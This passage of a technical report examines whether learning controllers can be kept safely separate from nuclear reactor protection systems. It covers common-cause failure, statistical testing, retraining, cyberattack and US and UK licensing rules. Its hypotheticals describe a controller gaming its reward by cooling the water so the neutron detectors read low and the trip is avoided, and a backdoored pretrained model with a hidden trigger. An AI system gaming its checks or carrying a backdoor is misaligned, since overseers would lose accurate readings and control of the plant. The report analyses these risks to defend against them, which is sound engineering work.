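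The claim about benefits is the hardest to prove. In Britain, as Mascherona and colleagues explain, the owner must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, because it can pass the first test and still be high. Adelard doubts that a small improvement in some situations would justify an AI component that adds new ways to fail.

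Suppose a conventional controller causes 0.5 demands a year on the protection system and a learned one causes 0.3. If protection fails once in 10,000 demands, the learned controller prevents one unprotected event in 50,000 reactor-years. Showing with 95% confidence that its demand rate is below 0.5 a year would take about 40 reactor-years, with 12 demands expected in that time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would also examine such a claim closely, because its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls for a robust justification if the owner of a computer-based control system claims fewer than about 0.3 failures a year.

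### Testing the barriers

The check on independence begins with a map of everything that connects the two systems. The IAEA describes a method that divides the plant's instruments and controls into blocks. Analysts draw each block so that they can credibly assume an internal failure, including a software error, will not spread beyond it. They then look for ways that trouble could cross between blocks, either physically, through a wire, or logically, through corrupted data. The method looks for three kinds of failure:

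- a control fault that upsets the plant and also interferes with the trip
- a hidden fault that leaves the protection system unable to respond
- a misleading reading, for example because accident conditions have affected the instrument

The map for a learning controller should include the cabinet where it runs, the computer that trained the rule, the laptop that installs it and the air conditioning. If one cooling unit serves a room that holds both the controller and the protection system, its failure will heat the electronics of both.

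Analysts next consider how each block could fail. For a conventional controller, they might list no output, a stuck output, an output that is too high and an output that arrives late. Nobody can complete such a list for a learned rule, so analysts should treat any output at any time as its single failure mode.

Fault injection tests the separation on real equipment. Engineers replace the learning controller with a program that behaves as badly as its connections allow. It might command the fastest rod withdrawal, flood the network or stop halfway through a message while the protection channels process a simulated accident. The engineers then compare the trip time with the time measured on a quiet network. A consistent difference of even a few milliseconds means that something still connects the two systems. Staff at Browns Ferry used a similar technique on the pump controllers after the 2006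 network failure. A test rig can only reveal connections that exist on the rig, so engineers have to repeat some of these tests in the plant.

The isolator voltage tests described earlier are simpler because each has a clear pass or fail. Response-time tests are harder because engineers cannot safely create a real power excursion to time the trip. They instead test the chain in pieces, from sensor to electronics, electronics to breakers, and breakers to falling rods. The pieces must overlap so that no connector or relay between them goes untested.

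These tests show that the equipment works on the day. Between tests, a channel can fail without anyone noticing. If it fails silently λ times a year and staff test it every T years, the share of time it spends in a failed state averages:

p ≈ λT/2

The 1% chance of failure used in earlier sections would fit a channel that fails silently once in 12.5 years and is tested every three months. Testing only once a year would raise that chance to 4%. With two-out-of-four voting and independent failures, the chance of missing a trip would rise from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million.

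American records show how important these tests are. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* covers failures from 1984 to 1998 at plants with Combustion Engineering reactors. Staff found nearly all the failed components through tests or routine tours of the plant, and discovered only two because a real trip was needed.

### Failures that channels share

The figure of 4 missed trips in a million for two-out-of-four voting assumes that nothing makes the channels fail together. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three fail and the system misses a trip is:

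Q = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

With p at 0.01, this gives the 4 in a million. Now suppose that a share s of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables all four at once, such as a wrong calibration procedure. The result becomes approximately:

Q ≈ 4[(1 − s)p]³ + sp

If s is 5%, the first term is still about 3 in a million, but the second is 0.05 × 0.01, or 500 in a million. The system now misses about 5 trips in 10,000, roughly 125 times as many as before, even though each channel is just as reliable.

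More channels of the same kind do almost nothing to help:

| Votes needed | Missed trips, all failures independent | Missed trips, 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 5 in 100,000,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 6 | 6 in 10,000,000,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

A second system of a different kind helps much more than extra channels, even if it isn't very reliable. If it fails once in 100 demands and shares no cause of failure with the first, both fail on about 5 demands in a million. If shared causes make the second fail in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail on about 5 demands in 100,000, which is still ten times better than any number of extra channels could achieve.

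The 5% is only an example, but the NRC's estimates from operating records show the same pattern. These estimates come from its study of Combustion Engineering plants, its *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and its companion study of Babcock & Wilcox plants.

| Reactor maker | Missed automatic trips per million demands | Share due to common-cause failure | Missed trips per million if operators can also trip the reactor |
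|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 20 to 22 | About 95% | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.5 to 7.5 | About 99% | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 0.8 to 1.6 | More than 99% | 0.009 to 0.84 |

These systems are far more reliable than the one in the example, but nearly all their remaining risk still comes from shared causes. The figures come from models that combine the failure rates of many components, because whole protection systems fail too rarely to estimate their reliability by counting failures.

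The last column shows how much diversity helps in practice. At Westinghouse plants, the manual trip cuts missed trips by about 75%, mainly because its signal bypasses two circuit cards that the automatic signal passes through. In one group of Combustion Engineering plants the reduction was only 13%, presumably because the manual signal still relied on the same switches as the automatic one.

Engineers can also be wrong about where the shared weakness is. After Salem, most estimates for Westinghouse plants ranked the trip breakers as the leading cause of missed automatic trips. The NRC found that breakers accounted for less than 10% of these failures and the two circuit cards for 46%. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant during a shutdown, and staff discovered the fault before restarting the reactor.

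About 80% of the common-cause events that the NRC recorded across all reactor makers came from wear or from parts that had drifted out of specification, and most left equipment degraded rather than failed. Software doesn't wear out, but the IAEA cites research that found mistakes in specifications and maintenance to be leading causes of common-cause failure. Two programs by different teams would share a specification error, so diversity in the code alone is not enough. If the main protection system might not recognise an accident, the IAEA advises giving the backup a different way of detecting it.

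According to the IAEA, diversity also has drawbacks: greater complexity, more unnecessary trips and more complicated operating procedures, which give operators more chances to make mistakes. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR still expects another to work without one.

ONR tells its inspectors to be wary when an owner counts several weaker layers as a strong one, because shared software faults are hard to rule out. If a safety filter, a fallback controller and an alarm each fail once in ten demands, multiplying the rates gives one failure of all three in 1,000 demands, but a shared fault could make them fail together more often. ONR would normally accept a combined claim of about one failure in ten demands, and expects owners who want to claim more to consider treating the layers as full safety systems.

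### Links that learning can add

Training creates connections that don't appear on a wiring diagram. Some have a documented basis, while others are inferences from how training works.

| Possible link | How both systems could fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator trains the controller and justifies the setpoints | An error in the simulator misleads both | Inferred for setpoints. The molten-salt study described earlier documents a similar link between a controller and its safety filter |
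| Training data comes from the protection system's sensors | A calibration error enters the learned rule and also delays the trip | Documented for shared sensors, inferred for training data |
| The same tools or staff produce both systems | One mistake appears in both | Documented by the IAEA for conventional systems, inferred for learned ones |
| The reward function penalises trips | The controller learns to avoid the trip instead of the danger | Inferred. Adelard mentions many anecdotal reports of badly chosen rewards with unexpected results |

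Using the same simulator to train the controller and derive the trip setpoints could be worse than an ordinary shared error, because training can lead the controller into conditions that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose the simulator overstates the margin to a boiling crisis when most of the power comes from the top of the core. Engineers who rely on it will set the trip too high for that condition. This may not matter much while the plant spends 1% of its time there. But if running this way produces slightly more electricity, a trial-and-error controller may learn to do it half the time. The plant would then be exposed to the error fifty times as often, even though neither the simulator nor the setpoint had changed. Deriving the setpoints with a different program and checking them against measurements would reduce this risk, as would testing the controller on a second simulator that played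 no part in its training.

A penalty on trips can encourage a controller to run close to the setpoints, but the controller can also avoid the penalty by keeping the readings low instead of keeping the core safe. For example, colder water around the core makes the neutron detectors outside the vessel read low. If the simulator includes this effect, a controller could learn to cool the water whenever power gets close to the setpoint. With detectors reading 3% low, a true power of 112% appears as 108.6%, just under a setpoint of 109%. This could happen without anyone telling the controller to distort the readings, and with every isolator and data diode working.

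A better reward function would penalise the simulated condition of the fuel, for which the training program has exact values. Engineers could also test the setpoints by training a second controller to bring the fuel as close to damage as possible without causing a trip. If it succeeds, they have found a gap in the setpoints, but failure doesn't rule one out, because the search may have missed it.

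Adelard expects commercial products to contain more code written by language models. Two suppliers with no other connection could then use the same model and end up with the same subtle mistake in their code. A safety case that relies on separate teams should therefore record which tools each team used.

### Thirty thousand simulated accidents

Another way to find out how often the protection system fails is to present it with many simulated accidents. If its true chance of failure is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below p, the tests have to be numerous enough that a system no better than p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

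(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, this gives:

n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At one test a minute, this takes three weeks. For 99% confidence, the number rises to about 46,000. If a test fails and the engineers correct the software, they must start again because the corrected software is a new version.

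ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best figure that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques, and GE Hitachi has set the same target for the BWRX-300's primary protection system. ONR highly recommends statistical testing but wants the case for software to rest mainly on examination of its design. Simulated accidents are the only practical source of the 30,000 demands that such testing needs, because a single reactor with one real demand a year would take 30,000 years to supply them, longer than all the world's reactors combined have operated.

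The formula is valid only if the tests are independent, they resemble the demands the plant will produce, and the engineers recognise every failure. After a question from industry, Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, examined what such methods require and found that the relevant annex of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, was not a helpful guide.

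Fixed protection logic meets these conditions fairly well. Each demand has a beginning and an end, and the correct response is to trip within a stated time. Testers can reset the logic to the same starting state before every test, and the test results remain valid because the logic stays the same for years.

A learning controller is much harder to test in this way. It acts continuously, so engineers have to count its failures over time instead of per demand. Most of its commands have no agreed right answer, and a harmful one may take hours to show its effect. Its decisions also determine which states it will meet next, so engineers can't choose a realistic set of tests without already knowing how it behaves. Testers of ordinary software can concentrate on values near the boundaries and expect predictable behaviour between them, but Adelard notes that AI can go wrong far from any boundary.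 Testing on a set-aside part of the training data can also miss errors in how the data was collected, because they affect both parts.

The controller can undermine the statistical evidence for the protection system without changing the system itself. Suppose the fixed logic has a flaw that makes it miss 1 in 500 trips when the coolant is unusually cold and none otherwise. With a conventional controller, 1% of demands involve cold coolant, so the logic misses 2 trips in 100,000 and has a 55% chance of passing 30,000 tests that reflect this mix. If a learning controller raises the share of cold-coolant demands to 20%, the logic misses 4 trips in 10,000, which is four times the limit that the tests appeared to establish. The protection system's owner would need to repeat the tests with the new mix of demands, or test each type of demand thoroughly enough that the mix does not matter.

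### What has to be repeated after retraining

When engineers correct conventional software, they can usually work out which functions the correction affects and retest only those. Retraining can change a learned rule's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. Adelard notes that even reordering the training data can significantly change the result. It expects almost any change to the data, algorithm or training process to require complete revalidation of the controller.

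The benefit of separation is that much of the safety case concerns equipment that retraining doesn't touch. If the controller keeps the same inputs, outputs and actuators, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Isolation tests and cable routes | Still valid |
| Trip response times | Still valid, if the new rule can't put more load on a shared network |
| Worst-command analysis | Still valid, if it allowed for any command |
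| Safety filter | Still valid if the filter works for any command, otherwise repeat |
| Mix of demands used in statistical tests | Check again |
| Controller's performance and its count of demands | Start again |

The count of demands is the hardest evidence to replace when a controller is retrained. Earlier sections estimated that showing a rate below 0.1 demands a year takes about 30 reactor-years without one. A single reactor could never collect that much if its owner retrained the controller every 18 months. Twenty reactors running the same frozen rule could collect it in 18 months, but a flaw in the rule would affect all twenty.

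Changes elsewhere in the plant can also make the evidence out of date. A new flow sensor with slightly different noise may take the controller outside its training conditions even though nobody has altered it. The IET recommends tracking versions of the data, algorithms, tools and third-party code as well as the hardware and software. Without these records, an owner can't be sure that the controller in the plant is the one that passed the tests.

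If a controller keeps learning in service, evidence gathered before an update doesn't count toward the new version, so a controller that updates every night never has more than a day of evidence behind its current version. Investigators would also struggle to explain an incident unless the plant had saved every version. Over time, the controller could adapt to quirks of the protection system, such as a detector that reads low, and come to depend on them.

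An owner could let a copy of the controller learn from new data without any connection to the actuators. Engineers would freeze the copy, test it and install it during a refuelling shutdown. The controller would adapt more slowly, but each version would have its own test results.

### Deliberate attack

Calculations for random faults assume that nobody coordinates the failures. An attacker who finds a way to alter one channel can usually alter every identical channel in the same way. In the common-cause formula, s is then close to 100%, and four channels give little more protection than one. The attacker can also quietly disable the trip first and then use the controller to create the demand. Multiplying the yearly rate of demands by the chance of a missed trip does not give a useful estimate of the risk from such an attack, because the two are no longer independent.

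Separation can stop some attacks. In January 2003, the Slammer worm reached the plant network at Davis-Besse in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and its protection system didn't use the network.

Attackers who target the protection system itself are more dangerous. In 2017, intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Staff had reportedly left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows reprogramming. The attack was discovered because the malware caused a fault and the controllers shut the plant down. A more careful intruder could have left the controllers running but unable to respond to a hazard.

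A maintenance laptop can carry an attack past a data diode. If the laptop that updates the protection system also installs new versions of the learning controller, frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to reach both. The two systems need separate maintenance computers, separate passwords and, preferably, separate staff. A switch that physically prevents reprogramming is stronger than a password, as long as somebody checks its position.

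Learning controllers also give attackers a new target, the training process. Many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained, often without full records of its code or data. Adelard warns that such a model could contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only in particular circumstances. If the trigger were an unusual combination of ten readings, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. The worst-command analysis still covers a backdoor in the controller, but not if the attacker has also raised a setpoint or altered the equipment that limits rod speed.

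Simulating 30,000 accidents can establish how well protection handles random demands, but no number of tests can establish that it will withstand an attack, because an attacker looks for the case the tests left out. Security specialists can try to break in, and each success reveals a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that those specialists did not find a way. A backup trip with no software is therefore valuable against attack as well as against shared faults, because an intruder would have to reach its wiring in person at each plant.

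## What regulators ask of learning controllers

Nuclear regulators have few rules written for learning controllers. They assign equipment a safety class based on what it does in the plant, and they require more evidence for higher classes. A neural network that smooths out small changes in power can therefore face much lighter requirements than an identical network that decides when to trip the reactor.

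### Safety class and the burden of proof

| Role of the learned software | Example | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control, with separate protection | Adjusts power by moving the rods | No command or failure can defeat the protection system or cause an accident outside the safety analysis |
| Indirect effect on safety | Estimates the feedwater flow that staff use to calibrate neutron detectors | Something else catches its errors before they reach the protection system |
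| Protection | Decides when to trip the reactor | It responds correctly and in time to every accident it has to detect, and rarely fails |

When a learning controller is outside the safety systems, most of the proof is about other equipment, such as the isolators, the limits on rod speed and the trip. A learned trip function has no such equipment to rely on unless the plant also has a conventional trip, and then the learned one adds little to the safety argument.

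In British practice, a protective system in Class 3 typically has to fail less than once in 10 demands, one in Class 2 less than once in 100, and one in Class 1 less than once in 1,000. By the formula in the previous section, supporting these figures with 95% confidence takes about 30, 300 and 3,000 simulated accidents without a failure. A frozen neural network could be run through 3,000 simulated accidents in an afternoon. But the main obstacle is the examination of the design that regulators expect alongside the tests, because an inspector can't trace a safety requirement to any particular part of a trained network.

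No regulator is known to have approved a learned function that decides when to trip a power reactor. The closest American precedent probably concerns calibration. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation by an NRC data scientist, cites two earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as useful guides. In one, from 2000, the staff accepted in principle that a plant could decide which safety instruments need calibrating by using models of how its sensors normally agree. Such a model can delay the discovery of a faulty channel, but it has no part in the vote to trip the reactor.

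### Advice from three regulators

The fullest joint statement by regulators is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's ONR and the NRC. They sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the software acts:

| | People can check the output before anything acts on it | The software acts with little or no human checking |
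|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Most freedom to use AI | The owner has to maintain the model and control changes to it |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Every output needs a robust check | The AI has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to limit the harm |

The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as possible examples for the bottom right of this grid. A person may be able to check such an algorithm's output in principle, but not before the plant has to act. Separate protection can meet the second condition there without proof that the AI works properly.

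The grid is less helpful when software affects safety indirectly. The regulators describe an AI system that studies maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and the reactor trips with it. If this raised demands on the protection system from 0.5 to 1 a year, and protection failed once in 10,000 demands, unprotected events would rise from one in 20,000 years to one in 10,000. An owner who graded the software only by what it is wired to would miss this increase, because the software has no connection to the reactor.

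The regulators address most of what AI needs through principles the industry already uses: simplicity, diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation. They advise owners to use the simplest suitable technology, which may rule out AI. If an owner does use AI, a simple conventional system alongside it may be the most effective way to stop unknown failures from causing harm.

Existing standards were not written for AI, so CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest a gap analysis. The owner of an AI control-room adviser would collect the standards on control rooms, safety software and classification, and identify the requirements that do not fit AI. They would then cover each gap with an AI technique or with a conventional system to which the standards fully apply. For a learning controller, an obvious gap would be a requirement to trace each line of software to a specification. A fixed limit on rod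 speed would be a conventional way to cover it.

Their advice on architecture, meaning how the AI connects to the rest of the plant, has three parts:

- **Boundaries.** Conventional systems limit what goes into and comes out of the AI, and isolation keeps it away from other equipment. If every output in the allowed range is safe, the owner can rely on the surrounding system instead of the AI.
- **Monitoring.** The plant watches both the AI and the physical process, for example for falling accuracy or attempts to manipulate the model.
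- **Modules.** Several small models with defined tasks replace one large model, so that staff can trace a fault and contain it.

The first part matters most because, the regulators say, "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Without that number, an owner can't include the AI's failure rate in a safety calculation, so the safety of the whole system has to come from equipment whose failure rate is known. Splitting a controller into separate models for rods, pumps and valves helps with diagnosis, but it also creates new ways for the models' actions to conflict.

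The regulators go further and argue that complexity makes it impossible to get significant assurance from testing alone. This is convincing for tests that try to cover a network's internal states, but less so for the statistical tests described earlier, which require realistic demands and no knowledge of those states.

The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that approval of a use in one country would not oblige the others to accept it. They also did not expect AI-specific consensus standards for nuclear plants in the near future. Adelard's report for ONR, published 18 months later, still relies mainly on equipment around the AI.

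### Gaps in the American guidance

The NRC sets out its detailed expectations in regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its rules. In October 2024 the Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, finished assessing where AI would not fit the guides. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, which Dennis lists. The right-hand column of the table below applies each category to a learning controller.

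| Category of gap | How it could arise with a learning controller |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A guide assumes that a person moves the rods or approves the movement |
| Special computations | A learned model replaces a calculation whose method the guide specifies |
| Preoperational and initial testing that may omit AI | Start-up tests cover the rod drives but not the learned rule |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | A guide protects the people in a control room that may be empty |
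| Periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting | Nothing requires a retest when the plant drifts away from the training data |
| Software for critical applications | The guide expects a specification that a learned rule doesn't have |
| Radiation safety support | A learned model estimates radiation levels that staff rely on |
| Training and human factors, among other matters | Operators learn how the equipment works but not how the AI fails |

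The categories on testing matter most for independence, because an owner could follow every guide and test each piece of equipment as required without ever testing the learned rule. The first category raises a less obvious problem. If a guide depends on an operator to notice a slow drift, and the controller has taken over the operator's task, nobody may be watching for the drift.

The institute recommended four new pieces of guidance covering data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also recommended studying other agencies' work and running a pilot program on AI that the industry is likely to use.

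An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. In September 2025 it favoured various kinds of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single agency-wide regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options were new regulations, reliance on existing AI standards, revising the 71 guides one by one, and doing nothing. It recommended that each technical field choose its own kind of guidance, starting with near-term uses such as equipment monitoring.

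Starting with uses that companies propose is sensible, but it gives learning controllers low priority. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete, and recommends that applicants talk to the NRC early. The agency's web page on AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from a September 2026 executive order that directs agencies to use that term for AI. In November 2026 the page listed a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan among the agency's accomplishments, but no guidance on controllers.

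### Fixed criteria and reasonable practicability

American regulation mostly requires a plant to meet stated criteria. If the protection system still works after any single control failure, and the accident analysis stays within its limits, the owner does not generally have to show that the controller is the safest available. British law also imposes the continuing duty, described earlier, to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

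The difference affects whether an owner has to install a safety filter. Suppose a filter would cut demands on the protection system from 1 to 0.1 a year, and protection fails once in 10,000 demands. Over 60 years, the filter would prevent 0.0054 unprotected events. If such an event costs £1 billion on average, the filter is worth £5.4 million. A British owner would therefore have to install a filter that costs £5 million, while an American owner could usually leave it out if the plant's accident analysis passes without it.

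For a very small reactor, the same unprotected event might cost £10 million on average. The benefit then falls to £54,000. A £5 million filter would cost more than 90 times that, so British law would probably not require it. Regulators in both systems can therefore require less of a small reactor, but the British owner has to compare cost and benefit for each possible improvement, including using a conventional controller instead of a learned one.

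The American and British approaches overlap somewhat, since Criterion 24 leaves room for judgement and ONR uses numerical targets. Each has a weakness with learning controllers. An American owner can satisfy the criteria on separation with a mediocre controller that trips the reactor several times a year. The British comparison catches this, but it depends on estimates of how often the controller will fail, which the regulators themselves say nobody can calculate. Assuming a deliberately high failure rate avoids the problem but makes the controller's benefits harder to demonstrate.

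### Parts 53 and 57

In the United States, the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, its first new reactor licensing framework in decades, on 25 March 2026. The framework is for new kinds of reactor and gives applicants more freedom to base design and operation on risk analyses. According to *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, it also permits remote operation, smaller crews and "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which can limit the effects of an accident without help from operators.

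Risk analysis works well for pumps and breakers with long failure records. A learned rule has no such record, and an applicant who guessed its failure rate could make the protection system look less important than it is. The cautious choice is to assume the rule will issue the worst command, as in the earlier analysis.

Part 57 covers microreactors, which are very small and could be mass-produced in factories, and other reactors with similarly low risk. The NRC proposed the rule on 1 May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). An executive order required a final rule by 23 November. On 28 October, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order, so Part 57 was not yet final. It is unclear whether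 the NRC met the deadline, and the final text may differ from the provisions below.

| Subject | Proposal | Effect on a learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | An accident may give a member of the public at most 1 rem (10 millisieverts), and the reactor may hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium | Limits the harm from any failure, including a bad command |
| Shutdown | The reactor has to shut down quickly when necessary, and power has to fall as temperature rises | Keeps both the trip and negative feedback |
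| Cooling | Highly reliable passive systems have to keep the reactor cool if the main cooling fails | Removes some of the need for powered emergency cooling |
| General Design Criteria | Applicants may use them as guidance but don't have to meet them | Makes Criterion 24 on separation optional |
| Load following | Output may change automatically on an outside signal if safeguards are in place | Allows the controller to follow electricity demand |
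| Remote and autonomous operation | The applicant has to describe the design features that support it | Sets no separate test for learned software |

The proposal keeps a general requirement for defence in depth, which it defines as at least two independent and redundant layers, with no exclusive reliance on any one. A designer could satisfy this with a trip and a strong fuel coating, even if the trip shared a computer with the controller. Criterion 24 would address the shared computer directly. The NRC expects applicants to write their own design criteria, so the separation of control from protection would depend on whether an applicant proposed it and the reviewers insisted on it.

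Rules for larger reactors may move in the same direction. The July 2026 proposal described earlier would let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without an exemption. Patel (2026) writes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that it may be the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

The change on load following is more specific. Existing American rules don't allow a plant's output to change automatically in response to outside instructions, so a controller like the French one that tracks demand would need an exemption or a person in the loop. Part 57 would lift the ban if the plant has suitable safeguards. The NRC explains that these may be automated control systems, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who can intervene at once. If an automated control system alone is enough, as the "or" suggests, a learning controller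 might count as the safeguard against its own mistakes. The final rule would be stronger if it required at least one safeguard outside the controller.

### How the accident analysis sets the class

Applicants under Part 57 could show in two ways that they meet the 1-rem limit, and their choice affects how much they must know about the controller.

In a *maximum hypothetical accident* analysis, the analyst assumes a severe release of radioactive material, however unlikely, and calculates the dose without having to explain how the accident began. If the assumed release is as bad as physics allows, the analysis covers every sequence of commands a learning controller could issue. It is a more extreme version of the worst-command analysis described earlier.

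A *maximum credible accident* leaves out events that the applicant can show to be unrealistic. Using one takes more analysis but can justify a smaller site and reduce the amount of equipment classed as safety-related. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries and safety classifications because their owners chose different methods.

Under the second method, an analyst must decide which of a learning controller's commands are credible. The analyst might dismiss a simultaneous rod withdrawal and surge of cold coolant as two unlikely faults, even though one learned rule could command both. If the analysis omits that combination, the equipment that would have stopped it may not be classified as safety-related. An owner who wants to use a learning controller should therefore choose the first method or treat every command the actuators can carry out as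 credible.

Applicants could also supply their own definitions of terms in the rule, including "safety-related", if their safety analysis supports them. This is useful for designs that don't resemble a water-cooled reactor. It also means that a reviewer who sees a controller labeled "not safety-related" has to find out how the applicant defines the term.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Part 57 defines autonomous operation as running the plant and keeping it safe, in both normal operation and accidents, "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input". A reactor that meets this definition regulates itself through physical effects, such as losing reactivity as it warms.

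A reactor that needs a learning controller to hold its power steady does not fit this definition, even if nobody is on site, because a learning controller is an active control system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use "autonomy" in almost the opposite sense, to mean a capability based on intelligence that lets a system respond to situations its designers did not anticipate. They contrast it with automation, which follows fixed rules, and give reactor protection systems as an example of automation.

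Much of the argument for lighter regulation depends on the first meaning. A core that settles at a safe temperature without any control needs little supervision. That doesn't show that software can safely run a core that would become unsafe without it. An applicant might cite the core's tendency to settle as a reason for fewer staff, then add a controller that can override that tendency by moving rods. The applicant would then need to show that the reactor still settles safely after the worst rod movement.

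The proposed rules for operators leave the same gap. They set detailed conditions for a person who moves a control rod but require no equivalent examination of a program that moves it thousands of times a day. Only licensed people could operate the controls that directly affect reactivity. Where no operator action is needed to stay within the 1-rem limit, the plant could use "generally licensed" operators. The plant's owner would train and examine them under a program that the NRC oversees, and they would not need the medical checks that other operators do.

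The NRC has not settled how to regulate remote and autonomous operation, which it describes as "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry". In its proposal, the NRC asks the public whether to allow such operation at plants where an accident would have low consequences, and what further requirements should apply.

### The dispute over small reactors

Supporters of lighter rules argue that many microreactors can't cause the accidents that the existing rules are meant to prevent. POWER Magazine points to cooling by gravity and natural convection and to designs that need little or no operator action when something goes wrong. In its account, a single licensed operator could oversee a fleet under Part 57. The dose limit supports the argument, since Part 57 would allow an accident dose of only 1 rem, compared with the 25 rem that American rules use for siting large plants.

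Critics question whether the rule would allow only reactors of this kind. At a public meeting in May 2026, a participant cited a letter in which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found the proposal too broad. The NRC's summary of the meeting, *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), records the question but no answer.

The fuel limit shows why breadth is a fair concern. The NRC chose 10 tonnes partly to restrict decay heat, but decay heat depends on how much power the fuel has been producing. Even excluding light-water reactors, the designs in the NRC's comparison range from about 5 to 2,250 megawatts of heat. One hour after shutdown, a water-cooled reactor that had been producing 250 megawatts from 10 tonnes of fuel would still produce about 3 megawatts. Without cooling, its fuel would warm by about one degree a second, much like the fuel in a large plant. The same amount of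 fuel in a 5-megawatt reactor would warm 50 times more slowly.

The total heat is still far smaller than in a large plant, which makes passive cooling easier, and an applicant would have to show that the cooling works. But the 10-tonne limit is a poor guide to how long the protection system has to respond. The NRC asks in its proposal whether to replace it with a limit on how fast uncooled fuel would heat up, which would be a better measure for judging a learning controller.

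In the proposal, the NRC also invites comment on how far its guidance should treat the single-failure criterion as a desirable feature rather than a limiting factor for designs with large safety margins. The criterion is the long-standing requirement that safety equipment still work after any one component fails. The NRC argues that it has never been sufficient by itself and can be needlessly strict for designs that rely mainly on physical processes for safety. Relaxing the criterion is reasonable for a pump that the reactor can do without, but it is riskier for the reactor trip, because a learning controller adds ways to create a demand for a trip while a single component has failed.

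Remote operation also raises a security concern. One participant at the meeting asked whether the rule would keep cybersecurity protections. The proposal requires a cybersecurity program scaled to the consequences of an attack. A modest program may be enough for a reactor that meets the dose limit whatever its controls do. But if the dose calculation assumes that the trip works, the calculation is no longer valid once an attacker can reach the trip.

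Judging each reactor alone is harder to justify when there are many identical ones. The NRC's cost analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each ran one reactor with one demand a year on its protection system, and protection failed once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected event would occur about every four and a half years across the fleet. The dose limit would still keep the consequences of each event small if the accident analyses are right.

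A shared learned rule could also cause many demands on protection systems at once. If 50 reactors run the same rule and a change in the electricity grid exposes a flaw in it, all 50 protection systems may have to act within minutes, while one operator watches 50 sets of alarms. If the protection systems fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 0.5%. If the grid change also exposes a flaw in the protection systems, many could fail together. Installing a new version of the rule on a few reactors first would limit the number exposed to a new flaw.

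Another participant asked whether the dose limit applies to each reactor or to a group of connected reactors. Ten reactors on one site could each meet the 1-rem limit and together give a person nearby 10 rem. Ten independent failures at the same time are too unlikely to worry about, but one learned rule could cause all ten reactors to fail together. The proposal would have applicants set limits on the number of reactors at a site and assess the hazards that work on one reactor creates for the others. That assessment could be extended slightly to cover the hazard from software the reactors share.

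Early trials could narrow the disagreement. The rule that gHale reported in October lets applicants use test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy and the Department of War, but the NRC still evaluates safety independently. Operators could run a frozen learning controller on a demonstration reactor for a few years and count the demands on the protection system. They could also give the controller deliberately bad commands, which the Purdue test did not do, to see whether the protection system stops them.
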